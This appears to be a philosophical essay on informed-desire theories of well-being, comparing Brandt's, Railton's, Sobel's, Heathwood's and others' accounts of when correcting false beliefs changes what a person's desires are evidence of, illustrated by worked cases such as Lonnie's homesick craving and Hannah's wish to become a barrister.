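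Gregory points out in *Desire as Belief* (2021) that beliefs can be stubborn too. Someone may sincerely say that women and men are intellectual equals and still catch himself acting as if he thought otherwise. McCormack grants this and says the difference is one of degree. Gregory also doubts that all the supposed examples of stubborn desires are what they seem. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined poring over computer advertisements every week while judging that he had no reason to buy a new computer. In the 2017 paper, Gregory answers that Scanlon must have seen some reason to buy one, since he would presumably have accepted a free upgrade, and that his desire was weak even though it kept coming to mind. Gregory himself, for example, thinks about eating bacon sandwiches much more often than about avoiding torturing people, but his desire to avoid torturing people is far stronger.

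Addiction is a harder case for Gregory. A heroin addict may crave the drug while believing that there is very little reason to take it. Gregory suggests that a weak desire may be moving her more than it should, or that she is moved by a primitive drive rather than a desire, or some mixture of the two. Either might be true of some addicts. But if we call every craving that persists despite the evidence a drive, it is hard to see what could count against the belief theory. McCormack probably has the stronger argument about how often desires resist correction. Gregory's remark about the sandwiches is still a useful warning to onlookers not to confuse how often a desire occurs with how strong it is.

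Whether a surviving desire is evidence of anything depends first on what the correction was about. The nausea is a drawback of the third coffee, as the allergy was of the cherry pie, but if the coffee would taste as good as ever, the desire is still right about the taste. The mint, however, ruins the flavor that made the coffee attractive. McCormack allows that someone could judge that mint would make the coffee repulsive and still want a cup for its delicious flavor, but that desire is mistaken about the coffee on offer.

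A desire's persistence can also be new evidence of value, if the desire is more likely to persist when its object is good than when it isn't. Suppose Clare accepts the truth about her grandmother and still wants to go. If she has just got used to the idea, she would probably have done so even if the town were dreary, so the agent should keep his probability that it would suit her at 0.5. If she has spent the week reading about the town, he might think that her desire would survive with probability 0.6 if the town would suit her and 0.2 if it wouldn't, which raises his probability to 0.75. Ingrid's love of beekeeping is even better evidence, because in six years of keeping bees she has had plenty of opportunity to be put off.

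Occasionally the desire is right and the supposed correction is wrong. McCormack imagines someone who looks at two lines that really do differ in length but wrongly insists that the difference is only the Müller-Lyer illusion. Huckleberry Finn may be a similar case involving a desire, since he still wants to protect Jim while believing that he ought to turn him in.

### When wanting is what makes a thing good

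Neither theory helps people who think that desires make things good, since on their view there is no independent value for a desire to get wrong. David Enoch doubted that they had any grounds for setting misinformed desires aside. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) replies that they do, because such a desire is for the thing as the person falsely imagines it. For example, a woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without realizing that they are incompatible, so the marriage she wants is different from the one she would get.

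Sobel compares informing people about their options to a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. The testers might have the person rinse between samples, make sure he is equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case lingering toothpaste spoils the first. They are only trying to give him an accurate impression of each flavor, which they can do without any idea of which ought to win. Sobel thinks informing desires has the same purpose. Jian reports a similar view from Railton, that a desire involves liking a mental picture of the thing, and that experience of the real thing can show that the person doesn't like it after all. Jian calls this the genuineness account.

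Jian's objection begins with a distinction between liking and motivation. Liking something, in this sense, means being disposed to enjoy it when one gets it, while having a motivation means seeing some prospect in a favorable light and setting out to bring it about. A student can be motivated to become a successful lawyer and then not enjoy the work. If likings make things good, the genuineness account explains what is wrong with a misinformed desire. But if motivations make things good, a misinformed desire may be genuine, because the person does favor the prospect he has in mind.

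Jian's own feasibility account faults misinformed desires for being so likely to fail. Jian argues that, just as a belief aims at truth and is defective if it is false, a desire aims at changing the world to fit it and is defective if it can't. The account requires only minimal feasibility, so an easy goal is no more rational than a difficult one. Jian leaves open how feasible a goal has to be, and allows that a mathematician may seem quite rational in searching for a proof she will never find, as long as she doesn't believe the search is hopeless.

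Jian tests the genuineness account on a pregnant woman who wants to be a full-time mother and commits herself to it for better or worse. She is wrong about what the life is like, and she won't enjoy it, but she doesn't care. Jian thinks her commitment still gives her some reason to go ahead, and a feasibility account can allow this, since nothing stops her from becoming a full-time mother. Jian seems right about her reasons, but the case is less clearly a problem for Sobel. He asks whether she would still want the life if she knew what it was like, not whether she would enjoy it. If she really wouldn't care, she would still want it, and he could count her desire as genuine. The two accounts disagree only about a mother who would change her mind if she knew.

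The verdict on the gin case again depends on how we describe the desire. Sobel thinks the man with the petrol has obviously made a mistake about means, so his desire for gin is genuine. Jian supposes instead that a person wants, for its own sake, to fetch the glass of gin in front of him. He may know exactly what fetching a glass of gin would be like, so his desire is genuine, but no such glass exists. Here the feasibility account looks better. But suppose he wants to drink the liquid in the glass because he takes it for gin. That desire is feasible, so we need the genuineness account to explain what has gone wrong.

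| What the person wants | Would they want it as it really is? (genuineness) | Can they have it? (feasibility) |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time motherhood, whatever it is like | Yes | Yes |
| Full-time motherhood, but she would change her mind if she knew | No | Yes |
| To fetch the gin in front of him, where there is only petrol | Yes | No |
| To drink the liquid in front of him, which is petrol | No | Yes |

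Jian more or less accepts both accounts, suggesting that likings are the better guide to what is good for a person and motivations are the better guide to what the person has reason to do. On that view, the committed mother may have a reason to choose a life that isn't especially good for her. Someone deciding how to benefit her should then pay more attention to whether she would like the life than to whether she could have it. Some people would say, though, that living up to a commitment is itself good for her.

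Some desires pass both tests and still seem worthless. McCormack takes from Donald Davidson the example of a person who wants to drink a can of paint. Suppose she can drink it and knows that it would taste awful and make her ill. The philosopher Mark Schroeder, who thinks that desires are the source of reasons, accepts that she has a reason to drink the paint, but a minute one that her other reasons easily outweigh. He also says that we all have some reason to eat our cars, for the iron. McCormack thinks she has no reason at all to drink the paint. Whichever of them is right, correcting her beliefs about the paint wouldn't help her, because none of them are false.

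## Asking what the person would want if corrected

Nadia, Ruth and Daniel would all change what they want if someone told them the truth, unlike the woman who wants to drink paint. An informed-desire test is based on what a person would want if someone corrected the relevant false beliefs. Anyone applying it has to decide what to correct and how, whose wants to consult afterwards, and what counts as passing.

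Philosophers have made these decisions differently. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, David Lewis required perfectly accurate imagination, and Henry Sidgwick required a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting the thing would be like. Richard Brandt's and Peter Railton's procedures are two of the most detailed. They give the same answers about Nadia and Ruth but can give different answers about an alcoholic.

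### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Therapists often change what patients do partly by confronting them with facts. Brandt inferred that facts can change what people want, and he based a test on this inference in his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*. He called the procedure "cognitive psychotherapy", though it differs from what a therapist would offer under that name. In Brandt's procedure, according to Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly brings relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time.

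Suppose Daniel applies Brandt's test to his wish to be closer friends with Marcus. First he puts the consequences out of his mind to check that he wants the friendship for its own sake. He still wants it, so the desire is intrinsic. (Nadia's wish for a tutor would disappear at this step.) Next he learns that Marcus has been repeating his secrets. Hearing this once may not be enough, so Daniel pictures Marcus in the office kitchen, telling somebody from accounts about Daniel's divorce. He pictures it again the next time he is about to suggest a drink. Insults to Marcus, offers of a reward, and awe of another person's opinion must not influence him. Brandt even rules out artificially induced relaxation, because he wants only facts and logic to affect the desire. Brandt calls the wish irrational if it fades away and rational if it survives, where "rational" means only "not irrational".

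The repetition is there because people can know a fact and hardly think about it. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper imagines being 20 and knowing that the fear of dying from lung cancer will be terrible at 60, but thinking that 60 is too far away to worry about. This 20-year-old already knows the facts about lung cancer and could only take them more seriously.

Sennett counts four kinds of mistaken desire in Brandt's book, and dependence on a false belief is one of them. Another comes from a culture that instills desires artificially, as when parents teach a child to look down on manual work that the child would have enjoyed. A third comes from generalizing from untypical experiences, as when a man dislikes all dogs because one bit him. The last comes from early deprivation, which can leave a person wanting something far too much, such as money after a poor childhood. Daniel could state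 his mistake in a sentence, but the man who dislikes dogs may already know that most are friendly, so for him the procedure is closer to retraining. Piper describes it as essentially an attempt to modify childhood associations, partly by teaching people to discriminate better between things. One reply to Brandt, *Why being "rational" may not be so hot*, objects that nobody has all the relevant information or is free of faulty conditioning, so nobody knows for certain what is rational in this sense.

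A more serious difficulty is that facts have no effect on some desires. Brandt saw that a desire learned very early might resist every attempt to extinguish it, and he accepted that it would then count as rational. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. An alcoholic may go on drinking after losing his family, his job and his friends, and by Brandt's definition his desire for drink is rational. Piper adds that Brandt counts information as relevant only if it affects the desire. If medical articles about the liver don't affect someone's desire for alcoholic oblivion, they are irrelevant to whether that desire is rational. Stubborn cravings therefore pass Brandt's test more easily. Piper contrasts this with Mill, who thought that experienced judges choose the higher pleasures because they recognize them as higher. Brandt's test involves no such recognition, since a desire counts as rational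 if it survives exposure to the facts.

Sennett suggests that one could sort desires into three groups instead. Desires that the procedure alters would be irrational, desires that it creates or strengthens would be rational, and desires that it doesn't affect would be neither. This seems more useful to an onlooker. If a person's wish to visit a town grows as they learn about it, that wish is much better evidence than one that would have stayed the same whatever they learned.

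The procedure might also remove desires that contain no mistake. Anyone who pictured the same slice of cake forty times a day might well go off cake without learning anything about it. Piper objects that Brandt confuses conditioning with reasoning, and so identifies the desires that are psychologically healthy rather than those that are rational. The objection seems fair when applied to the repetition, but less so when applied to the facts being repeated.

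### Railton's informed adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines an improved version of an actual person, A. This improved version, A+, reasons perfectly and has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. Knowing what A+ wants for himself might be of little use to A. Railton points out that A+ wants no more information for himself, because he already has all of it, while A may need some badly. Similarly, someone who knows how a detective novel ends may not care to read it, and a trained wine taster may no longer enjoy the cheap bottle that everyone else at the table likes.

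So Railton instead asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. The wine taster can now recommend the cheap bottle, because the advice draws on expert knowledge but aims to suit the tastes of the person who will drink the wine.

Railton's example is Lonnie, who is traveling abroad and feels miserable and homesick. He wants to settle his stomach, and he craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He is actually dehydrated, which travelers often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and the dehydration worse, whereas plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even help with the homesickness. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows all this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids, which new tastes Lonnie could acquire, and what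 will happen if the dehydration continues. On balance, he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, or at least to drink them. The test concerns what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie, even if he might want coffee for himself.

Lonnie's craving could involve either of two mistakes. If he expects the milk to settle his stomach, he is wrong about means, and correcting him removes his reason for wanting it. If he only wants a taste of home, he is right that milk would provide one but doesn't know that it has a drawback. Railton can allow for the second case because he distinguishes *a* good for someone from *the* good for that person on balance. The taste of home could be a good for Lonnie even though he would be much better off with the water.

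Railton says that the facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear liquids good for him, and that they also explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to have them. Lonnie-Plus's desire doesn't make them good for him. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. If an ideally informed person gives a sample of uranium a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate, they do so because the laws of physics make the chance one in five, and not the other way round.

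Railton's question also works better for the alcoholic. A fully informed version of the alcoholic might feel the craving as strongly as ever and still want his actual self to be free of it. The craving would then fail the test despite his knowing all the facts. Railton admits that learning what one's informed self would want might not remove a desire, but he expects that a person who was vividly convinced of it would see it as a reason against acting on the desire.

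The change of question works only if the adviser can keep his own tastes out of the answer. Railton concedes that this may be psychologically impossible. The taster may sincerely try to choose for his old self and still be unable to believe that anyone could be happy with that bottle. Railton treats this as a problem of measurement, similar to how asking people about their preferences tends to change those preferences. He thinks it calls for caution rather than giving up the idea.

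### What the tests return

Here is how the two tests deal with false beliefs that enter a desire in different places:

| Person and false belief | Does the desire survive the correction? | What would the informed self want the person to want? |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia: a tutor will help with admission | The tutor, no; the school place, yes | A place in the lottery |
| Ruth: the love letters are in the blue tin | The blue tin, no; the love letters, yes | The biscuit tin |
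| Paul: wine would be a courteous gift | The wine, no; being courteous, yes | To take flowers |
| Daniel: Marcus is trustworthy | Probably not | Probably a friend who can keep a secret |
| Ingrid: local honey will cure her hay fever | Yes | To go on keeping bees |
| The third explorer: El Dorado exists | Perhaps, as a wistful wish | To look for something else |

Nadia, Ruth and Paul each give up the thing they asked for but still want the goal it was meant to serve. An onlooker can check this by correcting the one false belief and watching what the person does next. Nadia loses interest in tutors and asks how to enter the lottery, which shows that she still wants the place. Daniel, however, may just stay at home when he hears about Marcus.

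Ingrid's desire rightly passes both tests, because it no longer depends on the mistake that started it. The philosopher Donald Hubin makes a similar point about desires that began as desires for a means. He imagines someone who has so often had a cool drink after turning on a tap that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake. He says that whether her desire is basic depends on how it relates to her other beliefs and desires now, not on its history. She may have no false belief to correct, so her desire could easily pass Brandt's test. Her informed self might prefer her to have a more rewarding hobby, but might equally not mind.

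When a desire passes this test, we learn about the thing desired, and much less about the original desire. Clare's wish to see the town was no evidence about the town, but if the town happens to be lovely, a fully informed Clare might want to go there anyway. Railton has a similar case in Tad, another dehydrated traveler, who wants clear liquids, drinks them and feels better. Tad may know the standard treatment, or he may just have been lucky. His desire passes either way, but it would be sensible to ask him what to drink next time only if he knew the treatment.

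A failed test can be misleading too. The informed self of the man who is allergic to cherries would not want him to eat the pie, so his desire fails, just like the desire to drink from the bottle of petrol. But he is right about how the pie tastes. To see this difference, an onlooker would have to ask whether the man would want the pie if it couldn't make him ill. A test that corrects every mistake at once does not show whether the desire was undercut or merely outweighed.

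The tests can also lead us to recommend things the person has never wanted. Sobel supposes that he would love pineapple if he tasted it but has no desire for it now, and points out that eating some might still be good for him. Someone who only sorted his existing desires into good and bad evidence would never think to offer him pineapple.

### Why correct desires at all?

David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) what justifies correcting desires before counting them. As Sobel summarizes the paper, Enoch compares desires to a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery and clean the mechanism because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to show it. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it read would be right, and there would be no reason to repair it. Enoch thinks that correcting desires likewise makes sense only if they track independent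 facts about what is good for people.

This is no problem for an onlooker who treats desires as evidence, as one treats a watch as evidence of the time. Enoch is objecting to subjectivism, the view that things are good for people because people want them in the right way. Subjectivists who count actual desires get obviously wrong answers in cases like the petrol one. Those who count informed desires get better answers, but Enoch suspects that they have adjusted the theory to fit answers they already believed. Jian reports that Parfit made a similar complaint.

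Sobel replies that the correction does track independent facts, but these are facts about what the thing is like, not about its value. His ice-cream testers, for instance, could do their job double-blind. Sobel also doubts that anyone has rigged the theory to give particular answers. Critics often complain that nobody could know what a highly informed person would want, and someone rigging the theory would be unlikely to choose a procedure with such unpredictable results.

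A referendum may be a fairer comparison than a watch. The vote makes the law, whether or not there is an independent fact about which law is right. But if the ballot misdescribed the proposal, the voters would have good reason to vote again, because they approved something different from what they would get.

Sobel accepts that this reply supports an idealization only to the extent that it gives the person an accurate forecast. The reply therefore supports telling Daniel about Marcus, because Daniel then has a truer picture of the friendship he would be getting. It doesn't support picturing a slice of cake forty times a day if the later pictures are no more accurate than the first.

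Enoch also argued that subjectivists should start with actual desires, because the attraction of their view is that it connects what is good for people with who they actually are. Railton had said that an account of someone's good should not be intolerably alienating. Sobel thinks informed desires are connected closely enough to the person. If he would like butter pecan ice cream on trying it, it suits him, whether or not he wants it now. Travelers ask local people which restaurants are good, and a traveler would be very odd to refuse to ask because the desires formed after hearing the answer would seem alien.

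Subjectivists could try to avoid the dispute by using facts only to correct means, leaving people's intrinsic desires as they are, which is roughly Hubin's approach. On his view, as Sobel explains it, someone who is disappointed when she gets what she thought she wanted has found out that she never wanted it for its own sake. Enoch answers that Hubin still has to say why intrinsic desires count and others don't. Sobel takes this to show that Enoch's starting point would give authority to all actual desires, including uninformed and instrumental ones. If so, even the man's wish to drink from the petrol bottle would count in its own right, and Enoch seems to be asking subjectivists to defend a view few of them would want to hold.

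Dale Dorsey gave a different defense in 2017. He says that a misinformed attitude may fall short of really valuing a thing, whereas Sobel says that a misinformed desire is not really for the thing as it is. According to Jian, Dorsey thinks a person genuinely values something only if they would still favor it with full information about it and after considering the different ways it might be. If valuing is what makes things good, then full information is part of the theory from the start and doesn't have to be added later to get the right answers. In the abstract of a talk on the subject, Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles can be, and that subjectivism does require idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists think. Jian doubts that genuine favoring needs so much information, and cites the committed mother.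 Dorsey could reply that she has committed herself to motherhood without yet valuing it, but that sounds strained if she would give up nearly everything else for it.

Enoch rejected Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But he had already made a large concession in his first paper, where he allowed that someone who thinks our ordinary idea of value is confused, and wants to replace it, is in a better position to choose informed desires as the replacement. Sobel points out that many of the best-known defenders of informed desires, including Brandt and Railton, offered their theories in that spirit. Brandt wanted to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire. The forum essay *On the limits of idealized values* suggests another way out, that a person's hypothetical selves cannot settle what the person values unless he or she chooses to let them. Lonnie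 would presumably be glad to let Lonnie-Plus choose his drink, but he might be less willing to let Lonnie-Plus choose his religion.

More recent criticism concerns what the informed self's choice is based on. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) notes that Lonnie's case is easy because clear liquids are only a means to health, which nearly everybody wants. Zhuang imagines another miserable traveler, who is about to turn on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment, and listening to music would be good for him in itself. Zhuang considers three explanations of his informed self's choice and objects to each. If nobody else can tell what he would choose, the account seems to rest on an unexplained personal liking, and so to be circular. If the choice depends on his already being a fan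 of music, then his good is not independent of his present state of mind, as Railton wanted it to be. And if he would become a fan only once he was informed, it is hard to see what the festival offers him now, when he may have no feeling for music.

The first objection seems stronger as a warning to onlookers than as a refutation of Railton, since there can be a fact about what would suit the traveler even if nobody else can discover it. The third seems to leave out the part of Lonnie's case where Lonnie-Plus considers the new tastes Lonnie can acquire. The traveler's informed self could likewise ask whether the traveler would start to enjoy the music once he got there, though the answer may depend on how much of it he would have to hear first.

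## Choosing how much to correct

How much a person would have to learn matters even more when a choice will last for years. Hannah is 19 and wants to be a barrister. She is attracted by the work as she pictures it, with most days spent arguing in court, and doesn't much care about the money or the wig. In the kind of practice she would join, barristers spend about one day in ten in court and the rest reading documents alone. Her aunt wants to help and has to decide which of Hannah's desires to act on.

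The aunt could go by what Hannah would want if Hannah knew everything. She could instead correct only the false beliefs this desire depends on, and leave the rest of Hannah's mind as it is. Or she could correct nothing, and go by what Hannah actually wants for its own sake. These are policies about which wants to count, so an aunt who counts only actual wants might still think Hannah ought to hear the truth.

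### Correcting everything

Correcting everything saves the aunt from having to find the mistake, and it can reveal good things that Hannah has never thought of. But the requirements build up, as Shemmer (2011) shows in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. Many philosophers think the person must know about every life open to her, not just the thing she wants, because there may be something better. She must also be clever enough to understand what she learns. She must have experienced all of these lives too, since even choosing between two films would require knowing how each would affect her, which apparently means having seen them. Finally, she must be good at choosing means to her ends.

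Even a single fact can be hard to supply neutrally. In a 1988 reply to Brandt, David Velleman argued that the same facts move people differently depending on how people represent them. Hannah could learn about the reading from a chart of a barrister's week, from a film of someone turning pages until midnight, or from a barrister who loves the quiet. The chart might have no effect on her, and the film might put her off for good. Brandt wanted the information to be ideally vivid. *Goodness and Rational Desire* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2008) explains this as having it in plenty of detail, while alert and with no doubt that it is true. All three sources could meet that standard, in which case there may be no single answer to what a fully informed Hannah would want.

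The best reply is probably to appeal to Sobel's reason for informing people, which is to give them an accurate forecast. A film of a whole working day gives a better idea of the job than two minutes of the dullest parts. Sobel's reason helps less with facts that don't feel like anything, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of being struck off. For those, the aunt could trust only those of Hannah's wants that stay the same however she represents the fact, and accept that sometimes there won't be any.

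Some facts change what people want without giving them a reason to want something different. Allan Gibbard raised this problem in his 1990 book *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*. A man who vividly pictured his companions' digestive systems at work might lose all desire to dine with them. He wasn't wrong about anything when he wanted to, and dinner would presumably be as good for him as ever. His desire still seems to fail Brandt's test, because it fades when he pictures the facts. Railton's account handles this case better. The adviser may have no appetite himself, but he can still want his actual self to go, because he knows that his actual self won't be thinking about digestion.

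Railton's approach helps less when the adviser has to compare whole lives. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information approach is unworkable. Suppose a fully informed Hannah has to rank life as a barrister against life as a nun. According to Jian, Sobel thinks reports wouldn't be enough, and Hannah would need to know from experience what each life is like.

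*Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, distinguishes two ways Hannah could get that experience. She might live the lives one after another and remember them all. But if she has already spent forty years as a barrister, she can't find out what the convent is like for a woman who has never known anything else. Alternatively, she might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. The nun and the barrister may then each have preferred her own life, and it is unclear whose standards Hannah should use to decide between them once she remembers both. Connie Rosati made a similar objection in 1995. As Shemmer summarizes it, Hannah would have to occupy both points of view at once to compare them properly, but being in one excludes being in the other.

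Gwern describes two replies from graduate theses. Anton Tupa thinks someone can judge a life from facts about it, without taking up the point of view of the person living it. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs, breaking ties with a points system, and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. A commenter on Gwern's summary adds that two lives may be incomparable if some informed versions of a person would recommend one and some the other.

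These replies seem good enough for the aunt, who only needs a rough idea of which careers would suit Hannah. Gwern goes further and thinks Sobel's argument fails once we allow the informed self to make mistakes. That is reasonable if the informed self's verdict is only evidence of what is good for Hannah. But if the verdict is what makes a life good for her, it is hard to see what the informed self could be mistaken about.

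Hannah might also see no reason to listen. Shemmer imagines an uneducated laborer whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving theorems. That self's desire to tackle a hard problem has little to do with what a good life for the laborer would be. Railton's adviser is supposed to allow for such differences, but Shemmer objects that Railton doesn't explain how. Heathwood adds that the adviser might even find his actual self so pathetic that he wishes him ill. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. This circularity is a serious problem for a definition of a good life, but it needn't worry the aunt, who can be kind to Hannah without defining one.

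Rosati also suggested that the laborer might hear the verdict and deny that this other person is really him. She thought, too, that full-information theories leave out people's ideals about what sort of person to be, which can conflict with what currently motivates them. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that we can count a person's ideals as part of what motivates her. If Hannah wants to become more patient, her informed self starts with that ideal as well as her impatience.

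Don Loeb argued that full-information theories try to combine two ideas that don't fit together. As MIT OpenCourseWare explains his argument, these are that what is good for a person depends substantially on what she desires, and that it depends on how well informed she is. Brandt respects the first idea by asking how the person herself would react to the facts available in her time, but this leaves out anything she couldn't take in or scientists haven't yet discovered. Railton can include all of those facts, but then the desires that count belong to someone far cleverer than she is. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Loeb also objected that learning enough would take lifetimes. An imaginary adviser with unlimited time and memory could learn enough, but would be even less like the person who needs the advice.

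### Correcting nothing

Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, thinks that a theory of what is good for people can use their actual desires without correcting them. He finds two reasons why philosophers correct desires. Some desires seem not to count because they rest on false beliefs, and some things seem good for people whose ignorance is the only reason they don't want them.

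A theory based on actual desires can handle the standard examples of both kinds if it sets instrumental desires aside. Nadia's wish for a maths tutor was instrumental, so it never counted in its own right. A man with a bad back may have no wish to do a certain exercise because he has never heard that it would cure him, but the exercise would still be good for him because he wants to be free of pain. Neither case requires us to imagine a better-informed version of the person. Murphy sees no reason to discount a desire that was merely caused by a false belief, as with Ingrid and her bees.

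It isn't obvious how many desires we can set aside in this way. In *Structures of Dynamic Desire*, Chappell discusses Railton's example of someone who wants to try an exotic fruit because they expect a novel and pleasant taste. To Chappell this sounds like a purely instrumental desire, since the person really wants the taste. Perhaps Hannah really wants to argue, and becoming a barrister is only a way of doing it. But she may say that she has wanted to be a barrister since she was twelve, and that no amount of arguing in another job would make up for it. In that case her desire is both intrinsic and misinformed, and we can't use Murphy's strategy to set it aside.

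Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, accepts that such desires count but says others can outweigh them. He distinguishes two ways for something to be bad for a person. It is bad in itself if, of two lives otherwise exactly alike, the one that contains it is worse. It is bad all things considered if the person's life would be worse with it than without it.

In Heathwood's main example, a thirsty man wants to drink from a river that he doesn't know is polluted. Heathwood compares the man who drinks with the man who doesn't a few minutes later, before any sickness begins. At that point the drinker is better off, because he has everything the other man has and isn't thirsty. Later, the sickness frustrates many of his other desires. Drinking is therefore good in itself for him but bad for him overall, and we can say so without correcting his desires. Heathwood also thinks it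 is an advantage that we don't have to guess whether the man would lose his desire if he knew about the pollution. According to Jian, Eden Lin defended a similar view in 2019.

The example may favor the theory too much. Heathwood counts the man's desire to quench his thirst, and the man is right that the water would do that. Like the man with the cherry pie, he has only missed a drawback. Outweighing works well in these cases because the drawback is a rebutting defeater. It is much less convincing when the false belief is about what attracts the person, because the desire is then undercut.

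Suppose Marcus goes on repeating Daniel's secrets, but Daniel never finds out and it never causes him any trouble. The two become close, just as Daniel wanted. On Heathwood's theory, this seems to be a gain for Daniel, and a bigger one the more he wanted it, with no later disaster to outweigh it. Heathwood could answer that Daniel also wants people to keep his secrets, and that this desire is frustrated whether he knows it or not. That might make him worse off on balance. But this answer depends on how strong the second desire is, and it doesn't explain why getting the friendship seems hollow.

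Murphy could instead say, plausibly, that Daniel wanted only a friendship with a trustworthy Marcus and didn't get it. But the obvious way to check this is to ask whether Daniel would want the friendship if he knew the truth, which already involves correcting his beliefs.

Desires that disappear once we get what we wanted are easier to deal with. Henry Sidgwick observed that the things we want most sometimes turn out to be "mere dust and ashes in the eating", and thought full information would solve the problem because we would know beforehand. Heathwood solves it by counting a desire as satisfied only while the person still has it. On this view, a gadget from a late-night advertisement does its buyer no good if he has stopped wanting it by the time it arrives. If he is still delighted with it, Heathwood thinks he is better off, however manipulative the advertisement was.

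Another common reason for correcting desires is that people adapt to oppression. A woman who has learned to want very little could get all of it and still have a poor life. In *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, Lemaire (2020) argues that such cases count against idealizing desires, and that a theory based on actual attitudes can explain why her well-being shouldn't be restricted to getting those few things.

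### Correcting only what the desire depends on

Limited correction changes the false belief and whatever rationally follows from changing it, and holds the rest fixed. The aunt replaces Hannah's belief that barristers spend most days in court with the truth. She then removes anything Hannah believed only because of it, such as that the job would suit someone who hates silence, and any desires that depended on those beliefs. Hannah keeps her love of argument, her ambition, and her false beliefs about unrelated matters, such as who built Stonehenge. The corrected Hannah is so similar to the real one that her advice is unlikely to seem alien. She also doesn't need experience of very different lives, such as a nun's.

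The policy gives the right result for Gibbard's diner, who had no false belief about his companions' digestion. But the man with the cherry allergy may never have thought about allergies, and we want to tell him about his. The difference seems to be that he would give the allergy as a reason for refusing the pie, whereas the diner wouldn't give digestion as a reason for eating alone. So limited correction has to cover ignorance as well as false belief, but only ignorance of facts that the person would consider relevant to the choice.

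Correcting one belief at a time is risky because a person's mistakes can cancel each other out. Suppose a man wants to walk to the next village and has two and a half hours before supper. He thinks the village is 5 kilometers away and that he walks at 2.5 kilometers an hour, so he expects the walk to take two hours. The village is actually 10 kilometers away and he walks at 5 kilometers an hour, so his estimate is right. If we correct only his belief about the distance, he wrongly expects a four-hour walk and stays at home. If we correct both beliefs, he expects two hours again and goes.

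We can also miss that a desire rests on false beliefs if we correct them one at a time. Suppose someone wants to join a golf club because he thinks that his boss plays there, and also because he thinks that a famous footballer does. Neither has ever been there. Either belief alone would be enough to make him want to join, so his desire survives if we correct only one, whichever we choose. We have to correct both together to see that his desire depends on them.

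It is also hard to know when to stop correcting. Hannah may wrongly believe that every other job that involves arguing requires a law degree. This belief has nothing to do with why she wants to be a barrister, so at first the aunt leaves it alone. But once Hannah learns about the reading, she may want to give up on arguing for a living, and that new desire rests on her false belief about other jobs. The sensible rule is to check each new desire until none of them depends on a mistake. If Hannah started out knowing very little about work, this could bring her much closer to full information.

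When there are several corrections, their order may affect what Hannah ends up wanting, though it wouldn't matter to someone who only drew logical conclusions. If she hears about the reading first, she may be too dismayed to take in that the days in court are even better than she imagined, but if she hears about the court first, she may accept the reading. Sobel's ice-cream testers vary the order of the samples for much the same reason. The aunt could imagine both orders and treat any want that appears in only one as undecided.

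Being told the truth can itself change what someone wants. If the aunt corrects Hannah in front of her friends, Hannah may be so embarrassed that she never wants to hear about the law again, and that reaction has nothing to do with how barristers spend their days. To exclude such reactions, we can ask what the person would want today, with the same past, if she simply woke up with the right belief. Nobody can arrange that, but it is a better question than what she would want if she had known the truth all along, which gives the wrong answer about Ingrid. If Ingrid had always known that honey doesn't cure hay fever, she would never have kept bees and wouldn't love them now, but if she woke up knowing it today, she could still love them.

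The rule is least definite about intrinsic desires. When Nadia learns that the school uses a lottery, it follows that a tutor won't help. But if Hannah learns that barristers read for nine days out of ten, she could reasonably either lose interest or decide that the tenth day is worth it. In a more extreme example from Shemmer, a person's informed self goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. On the reading of Railton that Shemmer finds most coherent, the informed self can't justifiably want the actual person to convert too if converting would be unreasonable for that person. For the same reason, limited correction shouldn't include changes that the facts merely permit, unless there is good evidence that this particular person would make them.

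### What each policy advises Hannah

Under limited correction, the advice depends on whether Hannah would still want to be a barrister. If she would, she should become one. If not, she should look for a job with more arguing in it, perhaps as a negotiator for a trade union.

To apply Heathwood's theory, we have to add up her actual intrinsic desires. Each counts for its strength while it is satisfied, and counts against her by the same amount while it is frustrated. Suppose that her desire to be a barrister has a strength of 8, and her desire to spend her days arguing has a strength of 5. Here is how ten years might go, with these invented numbers:

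| What happens | Being a barrister | Arguing most days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She becomes a barrister and goes on wanting to be one | +80 | −50 | +30 |
| She becomes a barrister and stops wanting to be one after a year | +8 | −50 | −42 |
| She becomes a negotiator, never learns the truth, and goes on wishing that she were a barrister | −80 | +50 | −30 |
| She learns the truth at once, loses interest in the bar and becomes a negotiator | 0 | +50 | +50 |

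If Hannah would want to be a barrister despite the reading, becoming one is better for her than a lifetime of wishing she had (30 to −30). If the reading would put her off, it is best for her to hear about it now. So the aunt would give the same advice whether she corrected nothing or corrected only what the desire depends on. This is partly because a barrister will almost certainly notice how she spends her days. The two policies lead to different advice more often for people like Daniel, who may never find out.

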